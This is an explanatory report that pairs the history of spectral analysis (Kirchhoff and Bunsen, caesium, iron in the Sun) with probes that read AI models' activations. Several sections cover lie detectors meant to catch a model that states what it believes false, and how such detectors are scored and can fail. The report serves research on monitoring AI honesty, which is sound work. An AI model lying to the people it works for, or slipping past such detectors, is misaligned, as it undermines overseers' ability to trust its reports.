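# Detecting by signature before isolating: spectroscopy's elements and probes of AI models

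## What it means to detect something by its signature

In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860), Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen announced a metal that nobody had seen. Their evidence was a pair of blue lines in the light of a flame. They named the metal caesium the next year, and Carl Setterberg first isolated it in 1882, according to the word history *cæsium / cesium* (2023).

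Kirchhoff and Bunsen relied on a signature, a measurable pattern that someone takes as evidence that a particular thing is present. Signatures led to the discovery of caesium and later of helium, which astronomers detected in sunlight before anyone had found it on Earth. They also led chemists to claim several elements that do not exist. Since 2016, AI researchers have tried something similar with neural networks, the programs behind tools such as chatbots. They look in a network's internal activity for patterns that would show, for instance, that it is lying. They can read all of that activity but mostly cannot explain why it takes the form it does, and spectroscopists were in roughly the same position in 1860.

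This report covers what made detection by signature reliable in chemistry, where it went wrong, and how far anyone should trust a detector inside an AI model whose mechanism nobody has worked out. So far, lie detectors should not be trusted very far. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four of them at the UK's AI Security Institute and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. By October, however, *Telling FIBS* (2026) had reported probes that do better on some of the same models.

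### Elements and their lines

A chemical element is a substance that chemistry cannot break down into simpler ones. Water is a compound because an electric current splits it into hydrogen and oxygen, which are elements. Antoine Lavoisier used this definition in the late 18th century, but failing to split a substance does not prove that it can't be split. Wapstra (1991), in *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element*, recounts that Lavoisier recognised about thirty real elements but also listed a few very stable compounds that had resisted every attempt to split them. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), in its glossary entry *chemical element*, now defines an element as all the atoms with the same number of protons in the nucleus, which is 55 for caesium.

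In 1860, before anyone knew about protons, claiming a new element meant claiming that every attempt to decompose a substance would fail. Chemists normally had the substance in front of them when they made that claim. According to the Science History Institute's *Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff*, the first fifty elements discovered since antiquity were all found through chemical reactions or electrolysis. A claim based on coloured light alone was different because the chemist had not yet isolated the substance.

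A prism reveals the information in light by spreading it into a spectrum, a band of colours in which each wavelength has its own place, from violet at about 400 nanometres to red at about 700. NASA's *Spectroscopy 101* distinguishes several types of spectrum, three of which matter here. To a first approximation, a star or a lamp filament gives a continuous band with no colours missing. A hot, thin gas gives a mostly dark band with a few narrow bright lines, called emission lines. If the same gas lies in front of a bright continuous source, it absorbs some of the light passing through, leaving narrow dark gaps in the continuous band, called absorption lines.

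An element's bright and dark lines have the same wavelengths. Kirchhoff and Bunsen describe how a little lithium chloride in a gas flame gives a bright red line, which turns black when full sunlight passes through the flame. Gases in the Sun's atmosphere likewise produce dark lines in sunlight at the wavelengths of their bright lines, so a chemist in Heidelberg could use those lines to identify elements there.

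An element's signature is the set of positions of its spectral lines on a scale. These positions are useful for identification because they stayed the same when Kirchhoff and Bunsen varied the compound, the flame and its temperature. Brightness is less reliable because it changes with temperature and the amount of material.

### Activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. The numbers that govern those steps are set by training, not chosen by a programmer. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs come out right. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. In a large language model, each layer produces a list of thousands of activations for each small piece of text.

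Anyone who can run a model with access to its internals can record every activation, which brain scientists cannot do with a brain. But no concept stands out in the list of activations the way an element's lines stand out in a spectrum. Researchers first hoped to find single neurons that each stood for one concept, but most neurons take part in many concepts, and most concepts are spread across many neurons. A concept's signature therefore has to be a combination of activations.

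The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version with a network of three neurons. A researcher feeds it texts about cats in various contexts, averages the activations, and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). Read as a fixed weighting, those three numbers define a direction. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

A text with activations (0.9, 0.4, 0.4) scores 0.86 on the cat direction. One with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores only 0.15, because its very active second neuron has a weight of zero. If texts about cats reliably score high and other texts score low, the score works as a signature of cats. A linear probe combines such a direction with a cut-off score, and a training procedure usually finds the weights from labelled examples of texts about cats and other texts. The quality of the weights depends on those examples. A network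 might represent cats as pets and cats in biology along separate directions, and a probe trained only on pet stories would miss cats in biology.

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts lie along directions in a model, and it holds in some cases and fails in others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues list dozens of properties for which someone has found a direction, from the sentiment of film reviews to the latitude of cities. They also list counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single high-or-low score can reproduce. They argue that a claim about a direction is definite only when it specifies the model, the place inside it, the property and the test data.

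Unlike an element's spectral lines, a direction that works in one model isn't guaranteed to work in the next. Lithium has the same lines in every laboratory, so everyone can use one published chart. Lee and colleagues remark that physicists keep studying the same universe, whereas the models under study go out of date and are replaced by new ones with new activations.

### Detection, isolation, explanation

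Detecting an element, isolating it and explaining its spectral lines are separate achievements. Kirchhoff and Bunsen detected caesium in 1860, showing that it was present. Setterberg isolated it in 1882, obtaining the pure metal. Explaining why an element produces its particular lines took longer still. In 1913, Niels Bohr's atomic model traced the lines of hydrogen, the simplest case, to electrons moving between energy levels.

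Modern practice does not require all three before a discovery is recognised. Wapstra's report sets out criteria that a joint working group of chemists and physicists drew up for very heavy elements, which laboratories make a few atoms at a time and which often decay almost at once. The criteria require showing beyond reasonable doubt that atoms exist with a number of protons not identified before. The exact number need not be known, as long as it differs from all the known ones. The group also wanted confirmation, preferably from another laboratory using a different technique, since repeating the same procedure could easily repeat the same unsuspected error. It did not make this an absolute rule because the experiments are so laborious.

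The three achievements carry over to neural networks, though the second does so awkwardly. Detection means showing both that a score rises when the property is present and that it stays low when the property is absent. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern in one of Anthropic's models that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A detector of bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to those mentions, so researchers had to check that nothing except the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest response. Bridges and landmarks are confounds here because they accompany the thing of interest and could produce the same signature.

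Isolating an element has no exact counterpart in AI models, because nobody can extract a network's concept of a bridge as a physical sample. The closest equivalent is probably an intervention that changes one property and leaves the others unchanged. In experiments that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers add a direction to the model's activations and check that its output changes in the intended way but not in unrelated ways.

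An explanation of the direction would cover why training produced it and what the later layers do with it. According to the survey, a probe may show that information about a property is present in the activations, but it does not show that the network uses that information to produce its output, since information can be present without being used. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why some properties end up along directions in some models and others do not.

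### Known and unknown signatures

The sample that yielded caesium was a concentrate of mineral water from the spa town of Dürkheim. According to the University of Waterloo's *2019 International Year of the Periodic Table*, the spectroscope showed the usual lines of sodium, potassium, lithium, calcium and strontium, as well as two blue lines. Kirchhoff and Bunsen could identify the first five metals because they had already put known salts of each in the flame and noted where the lines fell. A match meant that the metal was present, barring contamination or a chance coincidence of lines.

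Inferring a new element from the two blue lines was much riskier. The catalogue had to cover the known elements well enough, and none of those elements could give unfamiliar lines under conditions nobody had tried. The scale also had to be accurate, because the fainter blue line was, in Kirchhoff and Bunsen's words, "almost coinciding" with one of strontium's, and the water contained strontium. The other line, as strong and sharp as lithium's, was presumably the main evidence.

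Wapstra's report distinguishes characterization properties, which describe a sample well enough to tell it from others, from assignment properties, which show that those characteristics belong to a new element. Very few measurements can establish a new element on their own. The report's one uncontroversial example is an element's X-ray spectrum, which gives the number of protons directly. Without such a measurement, Kirchhoff and Bunsen relied on a good characterization and the argument that nothing known matched it.

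AI research has both kinds of task. Using a probe is like detecting the five familiar metals, because the researcher names a property in advance and supplies examples of it. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, returns features that nobody specified in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes concepts as inputs to detection and outputs of discovery. It also notes that an "unknown" concept in this sense may be familiar once it turns up. A researcher who knows what surprise is may not have known that it predicts clicks on a headline. Caesium was unknown in a stronger sense, since no chemist could have recognised it when shown it.

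### Scoring a detector

Kirchhoff and Bunsen could test their method on salts whose composition they knew. Testing a lie detector likewise requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which statements are lies, and this is hard to get. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so a model trained to call the sky green may be lying, may have come to believe that the sky is green, or may be responding by reflex. Determining which requires establishing what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection.

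Suppose, though, that we know which of ten answers are lies. A detector gives the four lies scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and the six honest answers scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. It flags every answer that scores above a threshold, which its user has to choose.

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
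| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The documentation for scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recall on each class, which here means the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. A detector that never flags anything gets six of these ten answers right, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing by coin toss.

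AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains it more usefully as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The example has four lies and six honest answers, which make 24 pairs. The top two lies each score above all six honest answers, the third scores above five, and the last scores above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

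A probe that ranks examples well can still be a poor detector if its threshold is set badly. Cooney and colleagues rechecked a 2025 lie probe with a reported recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and after the correction recall was 73.2%.

The 1% matters because lies may be rare. If 100 answers in 100,000 are lies, a detector with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 75 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in fourteen is right. Ten test cases are too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate, because with six honest answers the smallest measurable rate above zero is one in six.

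## 1802 to 1860: how a spectral line came to identify an element

In 1802 the English chemist William Hyde Wollaston looked at sunlight through a prism and saw a few dark gaps among the colours. Joseph von Fraunhofer, a Bavarian optician, independently rediscovered them in the following decade. He had far better glass, and he counted 754 lines between two that he labelled B and H. He measured the positions of about 350, mapped them and gave the strongest ones letters. The line he called D, at the border of yellow and orange, was a close pair. A tallow candle gave him a pair of bright lines that, as far as he could measure, fell in the same place.

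Fraunhofer had an instrument for viewing spectra, a map of the Sun's spectral lines, and a match between lines in a flame and lines in the Sun's spectrum. The magazine Spectroscopy credits him with inventing the spectroscope, though many people credit Kirchhoff and Bunsen. But it was more than forty years before anyone could reliably use a line to tell what a flame or the Sun contained.

Meanwhile, observers recorded many more lines. In the 1820s John Herschel and William Henry Fox Talbot put salts into flames and saw different patterns of bright lines, and in 1835 Charles Wheatstone told metals apart by the light of electric sparks. David Brewster studied the dark lines and, according to *On the Lines of the Solar Spectrum*, divided the spectrum into more than 2,000 portions, compared with the 354 lines on Fraunhofer's map. But some of his lines appeared only when he passed the light through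 nitrous acid gas, which is a compound, and the Earth's atmosphere added others. Lines could evidently come from metals, compounds, sparks or air, and nobody had a way to tell which of these had produced a given line.

### The yellow line in every flame

The bright yellow line at D caused the most confusion because it appeared almost everywhere. Talbot knew in 1826 that sodium salts produced it, but he also saw it in flames where he had no reason to suspect sodium, and he wondered whether water was the common cause. In 1849 Léon Foucault found it in an electric arc between two pieces of carbon, where it could easily be mistaken for a property of electric light.

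Talbot reasoned sensibly that if a signature appears without its supposed cause, it probably belongs to something else. But it was hard to be sure that sodium was absent. In the 1850s William Swan pointed out how little common salt it takes to produce the line. Kirchhoff and Bunsen then reported in *Chemische Analyse durch Spectralbeobachtungen*, the German original of their 1860 paper, that they had found sodium on nearly everything exposed to air. They heated a hair-thin platinum wire until it no longer gave the line, left it out for a few hours, and found that the line came back strongly. Knocking the dust off a book several paces from the burner made the line flash up. Very few compounds lost their last trace of sodium, even after ten or more recrystallisations from water that had touched only platinum vessels. Kirchhoff and Bunsen traced the sodium to the oceans, where spray dries into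 salt dust that drifts through the air. They attributed Foucault's observation to a sodium compound in his carbon.

The line had been a correct sign of sodium all along, but observers were wrong about which flames contained sodium. They assumed a flame had none if nobody had added any, and no other test was sensitive enough to reveal the mistake, so a very good detector seemed unreliable. To correct the mistake, somebody had to start from unusually pure samples and change one thing at a time, because more observations of the same flames would not have helped.

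### The instrument of 1860

Bunsen's gas burner made faint spectral lines easier to see because its flame is very hot and gives almost no light of its own. The glowing soot in a candle flame produces a continuous band of colour that hides them. Kirchhoff and Bunsen bent the end of a fine platinum wire into a small loop, melted a bead of dry salt onto it, and held the bead in the edge of the flame. They aimed the spectroscope slightly above the loop, at the coloured vapour.

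The light entered a tube through a narrow slit between two brass edges. A lens at the other end of the tube, with the slit at its focus, made the rays parallel before they reached the prism. The prism was a hollow vessel with an angle of 60°, filled with carbon disulphide, a liquid that spreads colours more widely than ordinary glass. Each wavelength left the prism at its own angle, and a small telescope focused it into a separate image of the slit. A spectral line is one of these images, which is why it is straight and narrow. When the light contains every wavelength, the images overlap and merge into a band.

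To measure a line, the observer turned the prism with a handle until the line lay on a vertical thread in the telescope. A mirror on the same axis turned with the prism and reflected a horizontal scale. The observer used a second small telescope to read the number on the scale for that position of the prism. A box with blackened walls kept out stray light.

Kirchhoff and Bunsen used a telescope that magnified only about four times and a slit wide enough to blur all but the clearest dark lines in sunlight. They considered these the best conditions for chemical analysis, though they knew that a sharper spectrum would split many of their single lines into several.

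### The same lines from every salt and flame

Kirchhoff and Bunsen's chart covered six metals: potassium, sodium, lithium, strontium, calcium and barium. They first made each metal's chloride as pure as they could. They precipitated the lithium salt fourteen times and recrystallised the starting material for potassium six to eight times. For calcium, they dissolved very pure marble, precipitated the carbonate in two portions, and kept only the second. They used platinum vessels wherever they could, presumably because glass contains sodium; even the potash glass they tested gave the sodium line.

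The chart would have been unreliable without this purification. A lithium salt containing some strontium gives the lines of both metals, and a chemist who assumed the salt was pure would record strontium's lines as lithium's. Repeated purification shows which lines belong to lithium, because strontium's lines fade with each round while lithium's remain. The chart's matching of lines to elements therefore relied on chemical separation, an older method that didn't depend on light.

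Kirchhoff and Bunsen then tested whether anything besides the metal affected the lines. They compared the chlorides with bromides, iodides, hydroxides, sulphates and carbonates, and heated them in flames of sulphur, carbon disulphide, alcohol mixed with water, coal gas, carbon monoxide, hydrogen, and hydrogen mixed with oxygen. (The English translation has carbon dioxide in place of carbon disulphide, but carbon dioxide does not burn.) Changing the compound should have moved or removed any line that belonged to it, and changing the fuel should have done the same to any line that came from the burning, but the lines stayed where they were.

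That result linked spectral lines to metals. Kirchhoff and Bunsen called the work extensive and time-consuming and left out the details, so a sceptical reader had to repeat it or trust them.

They also overestimated the range of temperatures they had covered. They calculated each flame's temperature by dividing the heat released by the heat needed to warm the products. One gram of hydrogen burning in oxygen releases 34,462 calories and makes nine grams of steam, which they took to need 0.475 calories per gram for each degree:

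34,462 / (9 × 0.475) ≈ 8,061 °C

Kirchhoff and Bunsen put the sulphur flame at only 1,820 °C. The hydrogen-oxygen flame is nearer 2,800 °C, cooler than they thought, because steam takes up more heat as it gets hotter and some of it breaks apart. The flames were therefore much closer in temperature than they believed.

Kirchhoff and Bunsen also compared the spectra of metals in an electric spark and in a flame. They sealed two small pieces of a metal 1 to 2 mm apart in a glass tube and passed sparks between them, using separate tubes for potassium, sodium, lithium, strontium and calcium. Behind each tube they placed a flame containing the same metal's chloride. By switching the spark on and off, they could see without measuring that the flame's lines appeared at the same places in the spark's spectrum. The spark gave extra lines too, which they attributed to impurities in the metals and nitrogen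 in the tube. But a spark can also produce lines of the metal itself that are weak or absent in a flame.

The brightness of the lines depended on both the flame and the salt, with more volatile salts giving brighter lines. New lines also appeared as the light grew stronger. One barium line was invisible in weak light, but in strong light it was much brighter than another that had been easy to see before. Any line that appeared would be in its place on the chart, but some charted lines might not appear.

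Each metal kept its own lines in a mixture. Kirchhoff and Bunsen put the chlorides of six metals into the flame together, at most a tenth of a milligram of each. The sodium line appeared first, followed by those of lithium, potassium and barium. After some minutes, as these salts evaporated, the lines of calcium and strontium stood out clearly. A bead of sodium salt with one part in a thousand of lithium salt still showed lithium's red line, although the flame looked purely yellow to the naked eye.

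A missing line was weaker evidence than a visible one, because a metal has to evaporate before it can give any lines. Labradorite, a mineral containing calcium, showed only sodium until Kirchhoff and Bunsen moistened it with hydrochloric acid, which turned some of its calcium into volatile chloride. A marble from Auerbach gave no strontium line at first, but after they chemically concentrated the strontium from 20 grams of it, they got the whole strontium spectrum.

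Kirchhoff and Bunsen could sometimes check a detection by isolating the substance they had detected. They found lithium's red line in the spectra of seawater, tobacco ash and milk, and concluded, to their surprise, that lithium was among the most widespread substances in nature. The line was also strong in the liquid left over from salt production. They extracted half an ounce of lithium carbonate, as pure as the commercial product, from about four litres of one such liquid.

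### How little sodium the line reveals

To measure how sensitive the sodium line was, Kirchhoff and Bunsen burned 3 mg of sodium chlorate with milk sugar in the far corner of a 60 cubic metre room and watched a burner flame through their spectroscope. Within a few minutes the burner flame showed a strong sodium line, which took ten minutes to disappear.

They wanted to know how much salt had been in the flame at any moment. Sixty cubic metres of air weigh about 77,600 grams at the density they used, so 3 mg spread evenly through the room makes about one part in 26 million by weight. They gave this as less than one part in 20 million. About 50 cubic centimetres of air, weighing 0.0647 g, passed through the flame each second, and a second was long enough to see the line. The amount of salt was therefore at most

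0.0647 g / 20,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000032 g

or about 3 millionths of a milligram. The English translation of Kirchhoff and Bunsen gives a third of a millionth, which is ten times too small. The translator wasn't at fault, because the German original has 1/3,000,000 mg as well. The stated inputs give 1/300,000 mg, so the printed figure probably has one zero too many.

Their results for other metals support this. A quicker way to calculate how much salt passed through the flame in a second is to divide the amount released by 1.2 million, because 50 cubic centimetres is one part in 1.2 million of the room's volume.

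| Salt released into the room | Amount | Recalculated limit, in millionths of a milligram | Printed limit, in millionths of a milligram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chlorate | 3 mg | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Lithium carbonate | 9 mg | 7.5 | 9 |
| Strontium chloride | 77 mg | 64 | 60 |
| Barium chlorate | 300 mg | 250 | 1,000 |
| Potassium chlorate | about 1,000 mg | 830 | 1,000 |

Kirchhoff and Bunsen rounded the barium figure up generously, and only the sodium figure is far too low. They also described lithium as somewhat less sensitive than sodium, which fits the threefold difference between the recalculated limits much better than the 27-fold difference between the printed ones. Their calcium figure may contain a similar error. They called calcium about as sensitive as strontium but printed a limit of 6 millionths of a milligram, a tenth of strontium's. They did not give the amount of calcium salt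 they burned, so nobody can recalculate that limit.

The corrected sodium figure is still an estimate because it assumes that the smoke had spread evenly through the room. Kirchhoff and Bunsen stirred the air with an open umbrella for strontium and barium, but they mentioned no stirring for sodium. The line was strong at this dose, though, so an observer could probably have detected a smaller amount. No chemist of the time could have kept a few millionths of a milligram of salt out of a flame, which helps explain why the yellow line had misled people for decades.

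### Turning bright lines dark

Fraunhofer had matched bright lines in a candle flame to dark lines in sunlight. The lines in sunlight are dark because the Sun's atmosphere absorbs light at those wavelengths. In 1859 Kirchhoff passed sunlight through a flame containing sodium. When the sunlight was strong, the dark D line became darker, even though the flame emits yellow light at the same wavelength.

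Kirchhoff explained this with a general law. At a given temperature, a substance that emits strongly at some wavelength also absorbs strongly at that wavelength. Sodium vapour in front of a lamp therefore removes part of the lamp's light at D and adds some light of its own. If the vapour absorbs a fraction *a*, the result is

brightness at D = (1 − a) × L + a × V

where L is the brightness of the lamp at that wavelength and V is the brightness of a perfect absorber at the temperature of the vapour. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and V is 20. With a bright lamp, where L is 100, the brightness at D is 60, which looks dark next to 100 on either side. With a dim lamp, where L is 10, it is 15, so the same vapour gives a bright line. The dark lines in sunlight are not completely black either. They look black by contrast.

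Kirchhoff and Bunsen tested this explanation by trying to reproduce solar lines in the laboratory. They heated a thick platinum wire almost to its melting point, which gave a brilliant spectrum without any lines. When they placed an alcohol flame containing salt between the wire and the slit, a dark D line appeared. They got the same line by boiling sodium amalgam, a mixture of sodium and mercury, in a test tube in front of a glowing wire. This vapour was far too cool to glow, so the sodium line kept its position even at temperatures well below that of any flame.

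Other metals took more effort. Kirchhoff and Bunsen filled a small iron trough with a mixture of milk sugar and the metal's chlorate, sent sunlight along it, lit the mixture and watched for a dark line as it flared. This method reversed the brighter lines of potassium, strontium, calcium and barium. The strontium salt had to be very dry, because damp salt spattered particles into the flame. These dimmed the sunlight, and strontium's ordinary bright lines appeared, as the formula predicts for a dimmer background.

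### Iron in the Sun

A single match between a metal's bright line and a dark solar line proved little, because sunlight had hundreds of dark lines and one could match by chance. Kirchhoff's best case was iron, because all of the about sixty bright lines he saw in an electric spark between iron electrodes coincided with dark solar lines.

The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, in *The Principles of Science* (1874), sets out the calculation with which Kirchhoff ruled out chance. On Kirchhoff's map of the spectrum, the solar lines were 2 mm apart on average, and two lines less than half a millimetre apart were indistinguishable. Each solar line therefore accounted for a strip 1 mm wide out of every 2 mm, and a line placed at random had about one chance in two of seeming to coincide with one. For sixty lines the probability is

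(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 1 / 1,150,000,000,000,000,000

which is less than one in a million million million.

The arithmetic is correct. One-half is probably a little high, because the strips around closely spaced solar lines overlap and cover less than half of the map. Multiplying sixty halves together is harder to justify, since it treats the iron lines as independent. Spectral lines often come in groups. If one line of a tight group happens to fall on a dense patch of solar lines, its neighbours probably will too.

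If the sixty lines were equivalent to only twenty independent lines, the probability of a complete match by chance would be about one in a million. If they were equivalent to ten, it would be about one in a thousand. If instead all sixty were independent but lay where solar lines are crowded, so that each had a 0.8 chance of matching, the probability would be about one in 650,000. With both problems together, twenty independent lines at 0.8 each, it would be about one in 87, which is hardly conclusive. Kirchhoff's enormous odds therefore depend on an assumption he had not tested.

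Later evidence for iron did not need that assumption. In 1863 Kirchhoff published new sections of the map, drawn by his pupil K. Hofmann, in *Researches on the Solar Spectrum, and the Spectra of the Chemical Elements*. Hofmann found many iron lines in the yellow and blue beyond the original sixty, and all of them coincided with well-defined solar lines. For the comparison, sunlight entered through one half of the slit and light from the spark through the other, so the two spectra lay side by side in the same view and an error in the scale could not create a match.

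Cerium gives a rough estimate of how often lines matched by accident. Kirchhoff did not consider it visible in the Sun, and he marked only two of its roughly two dozen lines on the older part of the map as appearing to coincide with solar lines. This small sample suggests that the chance of an accidental match was closer to one in ten than one in two, which would make the case for iron stronger than he had calculated.

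Kirchhoff also treated missing lines as evidence against a metal's presence in the Sun. Many cobalt lines had solar counterparts but others, equally bright, had none, so he left cobalt undecided. Strontium and cadmium had only a few matching lines, which was not enough for him to accept either. By the early 1870s other observers had added cobalt to the list of metals in the Sun.

Ruling out chance still left other explanations. Jevons's general rule is to list the possible causes, work out how probable each would make the observation, and assign each cause a probability in proportion. A cause that nobody has listed gets no probability, however well it explains the observation. Iron vapour in the Earth's atmosphere, for instance, would have produced the same dark lines. Kirchhoff rejected that explanation because the lines did not change noticeably as the Sun approached the horizon, when its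 light crosses far more air. Lines that do arise in the air grow stronger late in the day, and Hofmann catalogued many of them.

It was also possible that some other substance shared iron's lines. This was a real concern for one or two lines, and Kirchhoff listed one solar line against both iron and nickel and another against both iron and magnesium, but it was much harder to believe for sixty. The brightest iron lines also matched the darkest solar ones, which Kirchhoff's calculation did not take into account.

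Potassium shows how easily a single coincidence between lines can mislead. In 1860 Kirchhoff and Bunsen placed its red line exactly on Fraunhofer's line A. The telescopes later used for the solar map magnified 20 or 40 times instead of four, and they revealed that the red line was a pair, neither of which fell on A. Faint solar lines lay close to both, but Kirchhoff could not tell whether they coincided with potassium's. He and Bunsen had used the same weaker instrument for caesium's two lines.

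## 1860 to 1882: caesium and rubidium, from spectral lines to metals

Kirchhoff and Bunsen had to rule out strontium as the source of the fainter of caesium's two blue lines, because a misplaced line could have ruined the case for caesium. Their telescope could barely separate the fainter line from a blue line of strontium. By modern measurements, the caesium lines lie at 455.5 and 459.3 nanometres and the strontium line at 460.7.

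### Two blue lines and no metal

Kirchhoff and Bunsen announced a fourth alkali metal, alongside lithium, sodium and potassium, in a few sentences near the end of their 1860 paper. In the German text they make this claim "mit völliger Sicherheit" (with complete certainty), a phrase missing from the English translation. They did not name the metal, describe any of its compounds or say which sample had shown its spectral lines.

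The sample was Dürkheim mineral water, which appears elsewhere in the same paper as an example of how quickly the spectroscope works. A drop of the water showed the lines of sodium, lithium and calcium. A drop of the brine left after salt production showed the same lines more brightly, and strontium's lines appeared as the sodium and lithium salts evaporated. Kirchhoff and Bunsen called this the complete analysis of a mixture of five substances. They listed no line of caesium or rubidium, although the water contained both.

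Kirchhoff and Bunsen needed chemistry to make the new lines visible. Hobiger (2008), in *Die Entdeckung von Cäsium und Rubidium von G. Kirchhoff and R. Bunsen*, gives the order of events in a summary of their longer 1861 paper. The untreated water showed only metals already on the chart, including strontium. They then removed the calcium and strontium, and as much lithium as they could. The remaining liquid showed sodium, potassium, a little lithium and the two blue lines. The University of Waterloo combines these two observations, as if strontium and the new lines had appeared in one spectrum, but Fruntke (2019) also says that the strontium was removed before the new lines appeared.

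That order is the best argument against strontium as the source of the fainter blue line, because removing strontium should have removed any line it produced. Strontium's other lines gave a second check. In a flame, strontium has eight prominent lines (six red, one orange and one blue), so a flame with enough strontium to show the blue line clearly should have shown some of the others too. Kirchhoff and Bunsen recommended strontium's blue line for finding small amounts of the element in limestone. A chemist who relied on that line with a sample containing caesium could have reported strontium by mistake, unless the stronger line beside it revealed the caesium.

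The treatment also indicated that the new metal was an alkali metal, because it stayed in solution with sodium and potassium when the calcium and strontium precipitated. Its spectrum also suggested this, since the alkali metals have few lines, while calcium, strontium and barium have many.

Kirchhoff and Bunsen had not yet isolated caesium when they claimed it was a new element, but they had removed most of the other elements likely to explain the line from their liquid, and they knew the spectra of those that remained. They had also found that changing the salt or the flame did not move a metal's lines, and they considered a line's position as fundamental a property as atomic weight. If they were right, a strong, sharp line in an empty part of the chart had to belong to a new element.

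Kirchhoff and Bunsen's chart, however, covered only six metals and left out some of those metals' weaker lines. One omission was a blue line of calcium, according to *Cæsium and Rubidium*, a notice of Bunsen's work in the American Journal of Science for November 1861. The two men knew about this line, but a reader who had only the printed chart might have taken it for a discovery.

Lithium also has a blue line. In an 1862 report reprinted in his *Spectrum Analysis*, the Manchester chemist Henry Roscoe and Robert Clifton heated lithium salts with powerful electric sparks and saw a blue line that seemed to coincide with strontium's, the one so close to caesium's. With three prisms and a magnification of 40, they could see that the lithium and strontium lines were about as far apart as the two yellow sodium lines. They had also seen two other lines that lithium and strontium appeared to share,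 but these came from strontium left in the air by an earlier experiment and disappeared when they used fresh electrodes.

A bigger problem was that several lines on the 1860 chart probably came from compounds rather than from the metals themselves. Roscoe and Clifton found that in an intense spark the broad bands of calcium, strontium and barium vanished and new lines appeared elsewhere. They suggested that the bands came from a compound, probably the metal's oxide, which the spark broke apart. Kirchhoff and Bunsen had tried many salts without moving the bands, but if every salt turned into the same oxide in the flame, that test could not have shown whether the metal or its oxide produced them. The bands still worked as signs of calcium or strontium, but it was now less safe to assume that an unfamiliar line came from an unknown element.

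These discoveries did not overturn the claim that caesium was a new element. Lithium's blue line needed far more heat than a gas flame could supply, and it matched only the fainter of the two caesium lines. Roscoe and Clifton also saw no lines disappear or move in the spectra of potassium, sodium and lithium, the metals that caesium most resembled. But nobody knew this in April 1860, and the evidence Kirchhoff and Bunsen had then did not justify "complete certainty".

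### Forty-four tonnes of water

Bunsen needed enough of the new substance to weigh. There was very little of it in the water: *Cæsium and Rubidium* gives not quite two milligrams of caesium chloride in ten kilograms. At that concentration, a drop weighing a twentieth of a gram contains at most

0.05 g × (0.002 g / 10,000 g) = 0.00000001 g

or ten millionths of a milligram. By the limits recalculated from the 1860 experiments, that is a little more than the smallest detectable amount of a lithium salt, but only about an eightieth of the amount needed for a potassium salt.

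Bunsen therefore had a nearby chemical factory evaporate the water in bulk, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry (2010). Hobiger gives the quantity as 44,200 kilograms, which the factory reduced to 240 kilograms of concentrated liquid containing roughly 180 times as much caesium per drop as the original water.

Accounts disagree about how much caesium the 44,200 kilograms of water yielded. Some give 17 grams of caesium chloride and others 17 grams of mixed chlorides. Hobiger's figures from the 1861 paper show that the second account is right, since they list 7.271 grams of caesium chloride and 9.237 grams of rubidium chloride, or 16.5 grams together. *Cæsium and Rubidium* supports this by giving a concentration of just under two milligrams of caesium chloride in ten kilograms of water. At that concentration, the water held less than 8.9 grams of caesium chloride, too little to yield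 17. However, Bunsen may have calculated the concentration from the same extraction, so this support is not fully independent.

Bunsen separated the metals in many steps. After removing the calcium, strontium and most of the lithium, he added platinum chloride, which combines with potassium, rubidium and caesium to form salts that barely dissolve. The sodium stayed in solution. The platinum salts look alike but differ in solubility. The potassium salt dissolves in 19 times its weight of boiling water and the rubidium salt in 158 times its weight, so a given amount of boiling water dissolves about eight times as much of the potassium salt. The caesium salt is the least soluble of the three. Bunsen boiled the precipitate with a little water, poured the water off and repeated this until most of the potassium was gone.

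Bunsen used a different method to separate caesium from rubidium. He converted both to carbonates and treated these with pure alcohol, which dissolves caesium carbonate but leaves rubidium carbonate behind. To remove the last traces of rubidium, he converted about four-fifths of the caesium carbonate to hydroxide and extracted the caesium with more alcohol. He repeated this until the spectroscope showed at most a very faint sign of potassium and rubidium.

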